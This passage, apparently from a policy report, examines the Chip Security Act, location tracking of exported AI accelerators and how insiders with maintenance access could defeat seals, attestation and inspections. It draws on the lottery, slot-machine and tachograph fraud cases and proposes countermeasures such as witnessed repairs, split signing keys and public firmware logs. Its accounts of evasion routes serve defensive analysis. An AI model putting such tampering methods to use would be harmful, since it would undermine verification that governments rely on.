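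The committee's March 2026 version of the bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The bill doesn't prescribe timed location checks, usually called pings. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location pings as the three main options. A company attestation here is a signed statement by the company, not a chip's cryptographic attestation.

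Some options are much weaker than others. A company can falsify its statement, as Company-1 allegedly did, and an inspection can fail if the operator has time to prepare. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes pings as the hardest option to evade. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September that they were also the cheapest. If that is right, Commerce has little reason to accept a company's statement alone when the chip can answer a ping.

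Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which doesn't guarantee that they will be random or at short notice. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the work with the hair dryer took place before the inspection. An unannounced visit would have left no time for it.

Rehman also shows how the deadlines lengthened between the bill's May 2025 version and the committee's version. The last column assumes the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines.

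| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

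NVIDIA's release schedule (section 3) would bring several new generations of accelerator by 2030. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

The reporting rule may be more useful than its place in the bill suggests. It would cover cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including evidence that someone tried to disable or spoof the check. A company would first have reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism, so ordinary network failures should not produce too many reports for the Commerce Department to handle. The bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, and the Megaspeed figures support the argument, because nobody can tell which chips are missing without a complete list.

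By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator they needed had approved it the day before. People familiar with the talks told her that the chip measures had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. As she describes it, the measure would have Commerce require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That wording would allow inventory monitoring alone, and an inventory kept by the operator is much weaker evidence than a timed reply from the chip.

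### Is tracking feasible, and does it need a backdoor?

The industry's main objection has been that the technology doesn't exist. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA had made a similar argument to congressional staff in 2025, according to a report by the news site Semafor, relayed by Freedom Bunker. Former staffers said the company had argued that locating chips would take entirely new technology, which would be easy to spoof.

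Foster gives a different account of NVIDIA's private view. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster is promoting the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's chips.

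NVIDIA now requires foreign customers to use its own location tool, so it can't easily maintain that such tools are infeasible. The claim about spoofing is partly right, as the unenrolled servers and the Hopper gap show, but spoofing is a reason to tie the reply to the chip's key rather than to go without a check. Nobody has published a large test of how often such checks would fail for honest operators, so "untested" is a fair description of the full scheme. The committee's text allows for this by requiring only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

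China has a different objection, which concerns backdoors. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would allow remote control. Its chief security officer then argued publicly that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers".

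Answering a location challenge doesn't give the sender any control over the chip, and Fleet Intelligence's agent is read-only. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are but wouldn't allow anyone to disable them. However, Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could operate. That would be a form of remote control, because whoever issues the licences could withhold them. Chinese buyers therefore have some grounds to suspect that tracking is a first step towards such control.

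NVIDIA can't easily prove its denial, either, because customers can read the agent's source code but can't inspect all the firmware and circuits underneath it. Buyers in friendly countries may have the same worry to a lesser degree, because Fleet Intelligence also gives NVIDIA data on how hard each chip is working.

### The right place, the wrong customer

A chip can stay where its licence allows and still serve a company that couldn't legally buy it. For example, a Chinese developer may rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will pass every location check. In the terms of section 1, this is a problem of use rather than location.

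A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence if it starts using covered chips already on its site to supply such a company. According to Martin, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

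To follow this rule, an operator has to know who rents its machines, who owns those customers and how much computing power they receive. A Chinese firm could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, much as smugglers buy through shell companies. The usual evidence is contracts, identity checks and bills, all of which the operator keeps. A trustworthy hardware count of the computation on each chip could expose an operator that declares less than it sells, but such counters are far from deployment (see section 6).

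The rule also burdens honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening and background checks must now go through another layer of compliance. He said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Tracking will probably spread fastest this way, because buyers who want chips soon have a strong reason to accept it.

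### Approving the site before the chips arrive

Officials can also examine a data centre before any chips are shipped. Since 2024 the US Commerce Department has let foreign data-centre operators apply for approval as "validated end users". An applicant describes its ownership, customers and security, and accepts on-site reviews. An approved operator can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

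Large buyers in the Gulf have applied for individual licences instead. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia needed US permission for the NVIDIA chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer. In November 2025 the department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

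Governments have few inspectors with the right skills, so third-party security consultants can do part of the work. A consultant can review the building, its network and its access controls before approval, and return later to check whether the operator has kept its promises. As with the laboratory evaluations in section 2, the weakness is that the operator normally chooses and pays the consultant, and both want the approval to go through. Consultants who work for buyers such as KAUST or G42 also stand to gain if governments make outside assessments compulsory. They must declare that interest when they recommend this arrangement in print, and readers should give more weight to reasons they can check than to the consultants' experience of their own projects. It would be better for the government to assign the consultant, collect the fee from the operator and receive the report directly.

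Even a basic site review would have tested the leases in the Supermicro case. If the average server cost $400,000 and drew 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need more than 60 megawatts before cooling. A consultant could ask the landlord whether the lease was genuine and the electricity company whether it supplied that much power. A site of this size should also be detectable in satellite images, since the classifier in section 1 found every facility over 10 megawatts in its sample.

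The buyer might reply that the servers are still in storage. That is believable for a few weeks, but accelerators lose value quickly, so storing billions of dollars' worth of them for months would raise questions.

Site approval is most useful if it produces a record that later checks can use. When the servers are installed, the consultant can challenge every accelerator, note the identity in its certificate and the rack it occupies, and send the list to the export authority. The authority then knows which chips should respond each day and from roughly where. If 40 of them stop responding, an inspector can visit at short notice and look for those 40 by identity instead of counting all the hardware on site.

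## How does maintenance access weaken these assurances?

Once accelerators are running in an approved site, people have to keep opening and updating the machines because parts fail, cables work loose and vendors release new firmware. Insiders with maintenance access do this work. They include anyone whose job allows them to open, repair, update, re-key, seal or inspect the equipment.

Suppose an inspector finds that the seal on one tray has a different number from the one she noted in March. According to the maintenance log, a technician opened the tray on 3 May to replace a failed accelerator, and a colleague fitted a new seal an hour later. The seal revealed the opening, as intended, but the inspector would find the same new seal and log entry if the technician had also soldered a probe to the board during that hour.

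The rule for updating a probability shows how little she has learned:

odds of tampering after the visit = odds before × P(evidence | tampering) / P(evidence | honest repair)

A new seal with a matching log entry is about equally likely after an honest repair or after tampering, so finding one barely changes the odds of tampering. An unexplained opening is much stronger evidence of tampering, because honest repairs rarely produce one.

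*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training, accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. It relies on inspecting the chip afterwards, because most such attacks do physical damage that is very hard to hide. This reasoning is good against an intruder but weaker against a repairer, whose legitimate work also leaves solder, scratches and new parts. It doesn't apply to someone who signs firmware and never touches the chip.

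The risk also depends on whom the insider works for. A cloud customer mainly worries about a rogue technician, whom the data centre's operator will usually help to catch. A treaty partner worries about a technician who is following the operator's orders, and whose work order and log the operator also wrote.

### People who open the machines

**Data-centre technicians** need to remove trays, replace parts, reconnect cables and restart servers. The seals and enclosures in section 5 and the network taps in section 6 depend on their honesty, and the taps are useful only if every cable still runs through them. If a technician abused this access, the verifier would have badge records, video, a work order and a new seal. If the technician swapped an accelerator, the replacement would also answer challenges with a different device certificate. Adding a passive probe would not change any of these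 records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that both sides monitor the entrances of a data centre, and projects that this will be feasible within two years because the fences and cameras already exist. It also proposes focusing the cameras inside on the chips. Both measures would help against someone who carries accelerators out, but less against someone who alters an accelerator and leaves it in place.

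Access records have ordinary errors too. In the settlement in the Indiana Gaming Commission's *Order 2024 73* (2024), commission staff alleged that two service employees of Interblock, a casino equipment supplier, had worked at an Evansville casino on 26 February using a vendor badge instead of the badges the commission had issued to them. The order cites an audit of the casino's vendor log on 1 April. Interblock agreed to pay $2,500 to settle two counts. An audit of this kind can detect the use of the wrong badge five weeks later, but it can't show whether the work itself was improper.

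**The manufacturer's repair staff** need diagnostic tools and settings that customers don't get, and they often work on a device at a depot, where neither the operator nor the verifier can watch. The verifier relies on these staff to connect a chip's identity to its physical condition, since a repaired accelerator may come back with the same key but a different board. The remaining evidence would be shipping papers, the manufacturer's repair record and perhaps a change in the chip's measurements, as with the memory repairs in section 4, and the manufacturer wrote most of that evidence.

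*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance in storage, in transit and at data centres. Repair depots should be under surveillance too.

### People who decide what counts as genuine

**Firmware signers** must be able to approve new releases, and secure boot and attestation both depend on them. A technician who abuses one repair can compromise the few accelerators in a tray, while a signer can compromise every chip that accepts the signer's key without breaking a seal or triggering a sensor.

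The best evidence of abuse would be a copy of the signed file kept by someone outside the manufacturer, because anyone could then prove which key had signed it. But a malicious release sent to one customer might never reach an outsider, and the manufacturer holds the log of what its staff signed.

Factory staff who load keys need access to the equipment that gives each chip its identity. If they write the secret keys into the chips, they could keep copies to use in other devices. A verifier might notice a device with a copied key only if it and the real chip both responded, or if a response came from the wrong place.

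Chips that generate their own keys remove that opportunity. The staff who certify the public keys could still certify one that belongs to no chip, as section 4 explained. The factory would then have issued more certificates than it produced accelerators. Detecting the excess would require someone to count both, and would also require a trustworthy count of discarded chips.

### People who do the checking

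**Seal custodians** hold the unused seals, the register of seal numbers and the reference photographs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, each with a unique identifier, as the most significant precedent for inspecting AI hardware in detail. These identifiers are useful only if the register is accurate. A custodian could make an opened tray pass inspection by changing an entry or supplying a second seal with the same number. A stock count or an independent copy of the register might expose this later, but the seal on the tray would look fine.

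**Laboratory staff** need design documents, source code and samples, and they learn about flaws before anyone has fixed them. Validation certificates and approved-device lists depend on their reports. A dishonest evaluator could pass a product that should have failed, though the laboratory's test records or a repeat test by another laboratory might reveal this. An evaluator could also tell an attacker about a known flaw. That would leave no trace in the product or the report, and the certificate would still accurately describe everything the laboratory tested.

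**Inspectors** need to touch the equipment, and they know in advance which devices they will examine. They eventually handle all the physical evidence in this section. An inspector could overlook an alteration or warn the operator which racks to prepare. Either way, the inspector would report "nothing found", as an honest inspector would for an untouched cluster. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case shows why someone might want such a report.

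The operator also has reason to distrust inspectors, who might copy secrets or plant a device. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a trade-off between transparency and security, because states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure. One answer in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* is to move servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral site so that inspectors needn't enter the data centre. This protects the operator's secrets, but it means that drivers, guards and site staff also handle the hardware.

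### How many openings would an inspector have to interpret?

Meta's 2024 figures for its Llama 3 training run, mentioned in section 5, were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them with a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The run used 16,384 H100s. Scaled to 100,000 accelerators, that is

419 × 0.78 × (100,000 / 16,384) / 54 ≈ 37 hardware problems a day.

A second Meta paper, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis and colleagues, 2024), covers two research clusters built from the older A100, with eight accelerators in each server. It gives 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one cluster and 2.34 in the other. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, or 12,500 such servers, would have about 81 or 29 failures a day.

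Not every failure leads someone to open a server. Meta's software restarted most of the interrupted Llama 3 work automatically, and a reboot or a new cable solves some problems. The last two columns below are based on a guess that half the failures lead someone to open a server.

| Basis for the estimate | Failures a day | Openings a day | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training run (H100) | 37 | 18 | 6,700 |
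| Research cluster with more failures (A100) | 81 | 41 | 14,800 |
| Research cluster with fewer failures (A100) | 29 | 15 | 5,300 |

These figures come from hardware already in service in 2024, so a cluster built today could do better or worse. The newer 72-GPU racks pack components more densely and use liquid cooling, which changes both what fails and what a technician has to disturb to reach it. The Llama 3 run also had 47 planned interruptions for work such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes. A firmware upgrade can alter thousands of machines without anyone opening them.

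One person could read the paperwork for 18 openings a day in four and a half hours, at 15 minutes each. Reopening every tray to check the work would be much harder, because it would roughly double the disturbance to the cluster and create a second set of openings to explain.

At the rate of accidental damage assumed in section 5, the cluster's 25,000 trays would also have 250 unexplained broken seals a year. Inspectors would investigate those first, so a careful insider would tamper with a tray during one of the 6,700 openings that have a work order.

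Those openings can let one person tamper with many chips. To alter 1,000 accelerators at four to a tray, someone has to open 250 trays, about one in 27 of a year's repairs. A dishonest technician who did that share of the repairs could reach all 1,000 without opening a tray that didn't need repair, provided each repair was on a different tray. The extra work would still take time on camera, and 250 unusually long repairs might stand out against those of colleagues. If the whole shift had orders to tamper, there would be no honest repairs to compare against.

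Repairs also make chip counts less reliable. Meta blamed 148 of the Llama 3 interruptions on faulty GPUs and another 72 on their high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults meant a replacement, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with the same fault rate would send about 9,000 a year for repair or scrap. An operator who falsely declared another 900 a year faulty, a tenth of that number, could move those working accelerators to a hidden site with a plausible reason for removing each one.

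### The man who wrote the lottery's software

The best-documented abuse of maintenance access to certified equipment comes from American lotteries. The Multi-State Lottery Association, owned by its member lotteries, ran games such as Hot Lotto and built the computers that drew the winning numbers. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 states and US territories used these computers. According to a lawsuit by players, *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), the association also developed common security standards for its members and inspected lottery vendors' sites.

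Eddie Tipton worked there from 2003 to 2015 and was its information security director for the last two years, according to CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), he built the software for that state's three generators, helped deliver them in 2004, sometimes had remote access for maintenance, and helped with a software update in late 2007. He also attended some of the security audits.

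The association would normally have had an outside firm verify its code before a lottery used it. Years later an analyst, Herb Delahanty, compared the software on the Wisconsin machines with the version submitted for that check and found that one file differed. The altered file made the numbers predictable on three dates a year, if the drawing fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. Forgrave writes in *The man who cracked the lottery* that this reduced the possible results of one Iowa draw from almost 11 million to a few hundred.

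The machines worked properly on all other days, so a laboratory could have tested millions of numbers on one of those days and found nothing wrong. Delahanty identified four affected drawings out of more than 300 in Wisconsin between December 2007 and December 2010.

Accounts differ on how the file got past the review. Fox News reported that someone installed the extra code after a security firm had verified the generator, a sequence Schneier (2016) highlighted in *Hacking Lottery Machines*. Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who claimed one of the jackpots, gave investigators a different account. He said Tipton had boasted of substituting the file during the review, while an outside auditor watched by video, and of matching the genuine file's size and checksum. A checksum is a simple number for catching accidental errors and is far easier to match than the hashes in section 1. Rhodes was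 an accomplice speaking under an agreement with prosecutors, so his version deserves some caution. On either account, the lottery ran a different file from the one the outside firm approved.

The first rigged drawing was in Colorado in November 2005, and Wisconsin kept its machines in service until the autumn of 2013. The scheme paid out $2.2 million.

No audit or inspection of the machines uncovered the fraud. Tipton's group tried to collect a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot anonymously, which Iowa's rules didn't allow, and the state refused to pay. Investigators had little evidence except a video of a hooded man buying the ticket. When they released it in October 2014, people in other lottery offices recognised Tipton's voice, including someone in Maine, where he had spent a week conducting a security audit.

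The prosecution's theory was that Tipton had used an authorised visit to the draw room to install a program that later deleted itself. He had entered the room on 20 November 2010 to change the clocks on the computers, which had no internet connection. At least two other people were with him, according to Iowa State University's *Hot Lotto scandal prompts security changes*, and a camera recorded only one second in every minute that day. A jury convicted him in July 2015.

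In January 2016 the analysis of Wisconsin's machines disproved the prosecutors' theory by showing that the predictable numbers came from code in the generator's own software. The prosecutors had the right man, but they had inferred the wrong method from a legitimate maintenance visit with a suspicious gap in the video. An inspector at a data centre could easily make the same mistake and might accuse an innocent technician.

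They found the code partly by luck, because Wisconsin had put its old machines in locked storage, while other computers Tipton had worked on had been erased or destroyed. Delahanty recreated the conditions of the four drawings on the original machines and got the exact winning numbers.

The delay also led Iowa's Supreme Court to throw out the 2015 conviction in 2017, because the time limit for prosecution had passed (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). Tipton pleaded guilty to a broader charge the same year, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years. He has since said that he was coerced into the plea (GGB News, *Convicted Lottery Scammer Tipton Out on Parole*).

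Officials replaced the Hot Lotto equipment, its software and the draw-room cameras, and the Iowa Lottery divided duties among more employees. Colorado now buys generators from an independent vendor, and two test laboratories and forensic auditing firms certify them, according to Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*. Separating the builder from the lottery is the more important of these two Colorado changes. A second laboratory adds assurance about the file it receives, but someone still has to check that the machine runs that file.

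### The regulator's engineer

Ronald Harris, by contrast, had access because he worked for the inspectors. In the early 1990s he was a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which approves and checks the state's gambling machines. His job was to look for flaws and cheating in the machines' software, so he could read source code that manufacturers showed to almost nobody else.

He used that position to alter slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. According to published accounts, he hid the change in the board's own testing tool, and inspectors installed his code while believing they were verifying a machine. If those accounts are right, inspecting more machines altered more of them, and inspectors would have officially recorded each one as having passed.

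The scheme ran from about 1993 to 1995. It ended after Harris moved on to keno, where players bet on numbers that a machine draws. He studied the number generator and worked out how to predict its results. In January 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at an Atlantic City casino, and staff became suspicious when he tried to collect it. The investigation led to Harris in his hotel and then to the slot machines in Nevada.

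A court sentenced Harris to seven years in prison, and Nevada barred him from its casinos. Those penalties did not fix the weakness in how the work was organized. One person could write the tool that everyone else used to check the machines, so the next engineer in the same job could have done what Harris did.

Verifiers of an AI agreement would also use the same tools at every site, such as software that compares seal photographs or verifies attestations. An insider who altered this software could hide the same tampering everywhere, so it deserves at least as much suspicion as the accelerators.

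### Workshops that seal the tachographs

Tachograph servicing is the closest parallel to routine data-centre maintenance. Tachographs, described in section 2, record lorry drivers' hours. European law requires an approved workshop to inspect and recalibrate them at least every two years. The workshop may have to break the installation's seals, which it then replaces with new ones bearing its own mark. It also has a special card for accessing the recorder's settings.

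A dishonest workshop can certify a recorder it knows is wrong, or reseal an installation that someone has manipulated. Police in Spain and elsewhere have caught approved workshops doing this. Their customers are haulage companies, some of which would pay for a recorder that undercounts driving time, so a workshop with a lawful reason to open the seals also has a commercial reason to cheat.

This evidence is less tidy than in the lottery case because it comes from many small prosecutions of different frauds. In principle, a false calibration can last until the next one, up to two years later, or longer if the vehicle goes back to the same workshop. A roadside officer who checks only the seals will see an approved mark in good condition. To discover the fraud, the officer needs evidence from outside the workshop, such as fuel receipts or toll records that don't match the recorded journey.

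The recorder stores which workshop card made each calibration, so investigators who find a false calibration can look up the workshop's other customers. This is an advantage over a plain seal, but the record can't establish whether the work was honest.

A 2014 European regulation tightened control of the workshops. National authorities must audit workshops' procedures at least every two years, carry out unannounced technical audits at at least 10% of workshops each year, and take measures against conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage companies. The regulation also introduced a "smart" tachograph, which can transmit signs of possible manipulation and the dates of recent calibrations to roadside officers, who use the data to decide which lorries to stop.

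### Where the comparison with AI clusters holds, and where it fails

In all three trades, insiders abused their access during a legitimate update, test or recalibration. The paperwork was in order because they were supposed to be there. A cluster whose hardware is opened thousands of times a year offers the same cover. Doug Jacobson, a computer engineering professor at Iowa State University, said during the lottery case that very little can stop a person with physical access and bad intentions.

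Wisconsin had three generators, and a thief needed only one altered machine on the right evening. Hiding a large training run requires altering far more machines, which helps the verifier because more machines must be opened, more people must be involved and there are more chances of a mistake. But this applies only to people who work on one machine at a time. Rhodes said Tipton expected his code to spread whenever somebody copied the software to another generator. A firmware signer can spread altered code just as widely without waiting for anyone to make copies.

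Remote checks should also make AI hardware easier to supervise. The lottery's computers were offline, and for years nobody seems to have compared the files on them with the files the reviewers had approved. Attestation makes that comparison in moments and can repeat it every day. It would probably have caught a file that Tipton changed after the review, but not if he had also been responsible for the reference measurement, because then the altered file would have matched. NVIDIA is responsible for the reference measurements of its own GPUs, as section 4 explained.

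State backing makes the AI problem harder than any of these cases. Tipton and Harris were caught because they had to collect their winnings in public, from organisations that wanted to know how they had won. A government that secretly trains a model has no winnings to collect. It can also pay its technicians well and punish those who talk. The Iowa prosecutor kept looking for more tickets after he had won his first conviction, but a government can decline to investigate itself.

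Governments still depend on their accomplices keeping quiet. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. As a rough model, suppose each accomplice independently has a probability *q* of talking in any given year. The chance that *n* people keep a secret for *t* years is then (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). With *q* at 1%, three people have a 79% chance of keeping a secret for eight years, while 50 people have a 37% chance of keeping one for two years. If fear or conviction reduces *q* to 0.1%, the 50 people's chance of keeping it for two years rises to 90%.

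Nobody knows the right value of *q* for technicians in a secret state project, and people who work together don't decide independently whether to talk. The calculation still suggests that a treaty partner should worry most about insiders who can sign firmware or certify keys. Altering thousands of accelerators by hand takes many workers, any of whom might talk, but signing one malicious firmware release or certifying a few thousand false keys might take three or four people whom the state has chosen for their loyalty.

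## What limits the damage an insider can do?

Operators have to keep repairing their machines, so a verifier needs each repair to leave evidence that the repairer can't produce alone. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return when an operator replaces failed hardware, but they don't describe the visit. The procedure below is one way to conduct that visit, using practices from nuclear inspection and payment terminals.

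### One repair, step by step

Suppose one accelerator in a tray of four stops working. Before anyone touches the rack, the operator opens a ticket listing the tray's position, the failed chip's identity, the parts needed and the expected time, and immediately sends the verifier a hash of it. If the operator later writes a ticket to cover an unexplained opening, the verifier will have no earlier hash to match it. But a technician who wants an hour inside a tray can still get a ticket opened by reporting a false fault or causing a real one.

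The operator's technician then does the work at the rack while a witness from another organisation watches without touching the hardware. The witness has photographs of an untouched tray and stops the repair if the technician brings out a part or tool that isn't on the ticket. This makes it much harder to solder a probe to the board, which takes time and equipment. However, a bored witness may miss a swapped cable, and nobody at the rack can see whether someone altered the replacement part before it arrived. Watching by video is weaker still. If Rhodes's account of the lottery fraud is right, Tipton swapped a file while an auditor watched him by video.

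The witness photographs the seal before the technician cuts it and compares it with the reference picture. This step is easy to skip when the seal is about to be destroyed, but it matters because an authorised opening also destroys the evidence of earlier unauthorised ones. Someone who has already broken in and left a passable forgery only has to wait for the next repair. The witness therefore keeps the old seal, and a laboratory examines a sample of them, though it will miss any forgery good enough to fool its own tests.

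The removed accelerator needs its own record. A dead chip can't respond to a challenge, so the witness has to identify it by the markings on its package. A dishonest operator could hand over another dead chip with copied markings and keep a working one. To make this riskier, the two people lock the chip in a container with a seal from each side, and the verifier tests a random share of removed chips to check whether they are the right ones and are actually dead. The verifier also revokes the chip's device certificate. If the chip reappears at another declared site, its first response to a challenge will raise an alarm, but this won't detect a chip at a hidden site, where the verifier sends no challenges.

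The replacement comes from a jointly sealed stock of spares, and the witness picks it at random so that the operator can't prepare an altered chip for a particular tray. Once the tray is powered on again, the new chip answers a challenge and the witness compares its device certificate with the register. This check detects a counterfeit or a chip from undeclared stock, but not a genuine chip that its manufacturer altered before delivery. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so examining some spares in a laboratory doesn't show that the rest are unaltered.

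The witness then fits a new seal from a supply the operator doesn't hold, and both sides receive photographs of it. The seal will reveal the next opening, but it also protects anything the technician has just hidden inside.

The server stays off the cluster's network until it passes attestation. Every component in the tray that can attest must do so, because the technician could also reach the other three accelerators and the network cards. This exposes old or altered firmware and missing components, but not a passive probe on the board, which doesn't change the components' responses. Harack and colleagues also describe "liveness pings", cryptographic challenges that hardware in service responds to every few seconds. These would reveal how long the tray was off, and whether a neighbouring tray stopped responding in the same hour without a ticket.

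Finally, a different team reopens some of the repaired trays, choosing them at random after the work is finished and giving little notice. Suppose the team reopens 5% of repaired trays and recognises half of the alterations in them. By the formula in section 5, someone who alters one tray has a 2.5% chance of being caught, which rises to 99.8% for 250 trays, the number in section 8's example. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 18 openings a day would need about one reopening a day.

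Emergencies need a separate rule. If coolant leaks into a rack, technicians have to pull out the trays before explaining why. A dishonest operator could cause a leak deliberately, so the verifier should treat every tray in that rack as suspect until inspectors have examined it.

### Splitting the signing key

None of these steps stops an insider at the manufacturer from signing malicious firmware.

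The manufacturer can reduce this risk by sharing the power to sign. In a threshold signature scheme, five organisations might each hold a share of the key, and at least three must cooperate to produce a valid signature. The result is an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no modification. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 50 chance of being willing to sign something malicious. That is the risk if one of them holds the whole key. If the key is shared and the five act independently, the chance that at least three are willing is about 1 in 13,000.

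The internet's domain name system protects its most important key in a similar way. The key is kept inside secured hardware, and staff can use it only at a filmed ceremony with at least three of seven outside volunteers present. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one ceremony by several days. That delay might be too long for a firmware patch that fixes a flaw attackers are already using.

A split key adds little if the organisations sign whatever the manufacturer sends them. Each organisation needs staff who can read the code, and the manufacturer has to show it to them. One split key also covers only part of the machine, because several components of an accelerator typically have their own firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that these components come from several manufacturers.

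An insider may not need a new signature if an old, flawed release still runs. With rollback protection, the chip stores a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware that isn't newer. Someone has to raise the stored number after each security fix, or the old release will keep working.

The manufacturer's reference measurements are also controlled by a single company. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could create their own measurements by together emulating an approved start-up on a system that keeps the prover's code confidential.

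### Public logs of firmware

A public log makes it hard to use a signing key in secret. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes such a log for Debian, a free operating system whose users download signed updates from a shared archive. The archive records every release in a hash tree, which hashes the releases, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. In a log of a million releases, a computer needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that its update is included. An attacker who wants to send a backdoor to one victim therefore has to record it in the log, where anyone can find it. A separate monitor checks the log for irregularities, such as a version number that does not increase.

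*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that the key's rightful owner can also detect its theft by monitoring the log for releases they never made. Logs of website certificates have already revealed this kind of misuse. In September 2015, Google found certificates for google.com that it had not requested. Employees of Symantec, a certificate issuer, had created them for testing, and the company dismissed those responsible.

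Since 2024, iPhones have sent requests to a server in Apple's private AI cloud only if the server attests to software that appears in a public log. A treaty could apply the same rule to accelerators and keep a server off the network if its firmware isn't in a public log.

Logging is less effective against someone with authority to publish. In the XZ attack, a contributor spent more than two years earning the trust of a small compression project before adding a backdoor. A log would have listed the backdoored releases as normal. But part of the attack code was in the release package and not in the public source code. *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, a 2024 paper prompted by the attack, proposes a check that would expose such a difference. Each log entry names the exact source code, so anyone can rebuild the release from it and compare hashes.

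Accelerator manufacturers keep most of their source code secret, so only approved reviewers could rebuild the software from it, probably in a secure room. They would also have to read the code, because a log entry alone doesn't show that anyone has inspected it.

### Permanent marks and sealed units

Manufacturers' repair staff sometimes open a chip's debug port to find a fault. Attestation can report whether the port is open at the time of the check, but a technician who closes it beforehand leaves no trace. The chip could blow a microscopic fuse each time someone opens the port and include the number of blown fuses in every attestation. The verifier would compare that number with the repair tickets. Samsung phones have a simpler version, in which installing unapproved system software blows a fuse and permanently disables some security features. It is unclear whether any accelerator on sale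 records debug access this way.

The count shows that someone used the port but not what they did. A strict verifier would keep marked chips out of declared clusters, so each debugging session would cost as much as a new accelerator.

Another measure is to stop opening trays on site. The technician swaps the whole sealed tray for a sealed spare, and a depot repairs the removed tray in front of staff from both sides. If each repair takes two weeks and there are 18 a day, about 250 of the cluster's 25,000 trays would be at the depot at any time. If an accelerator costs $30,000, spares for those trays would cost $30 million, or 1% of the price of the cluster's accelerators. Cankaya wants a whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so the spares alone would use up his ideal budget.

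A depot is much easier to watch than a data centre. It also concentrates the risk, because corrupt insiders there could alter all of the more than 6,500 trays that pass through each year.

### Records in different hands

If one security department keeps the tickets, badge records, video and seal photographs, one administrator can alter them all to match. The records are much stronger evidence if the operator keeps the tickets, the verifier keeps the seal register and a third organisation holds hashes of the video. An insider then has to alter records in three places or invent a story that fits all of them.

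Sensors can be divided up in the same way. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each monitoring device its own root of trust, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them at once. They also suggest that the prover, the verifier and a third party could each supply a system to record the same traffic, and a mismatch would alert everyone. But if all three systems use the same processor, they may share the same flaw.

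### Instruments that both sides must trust

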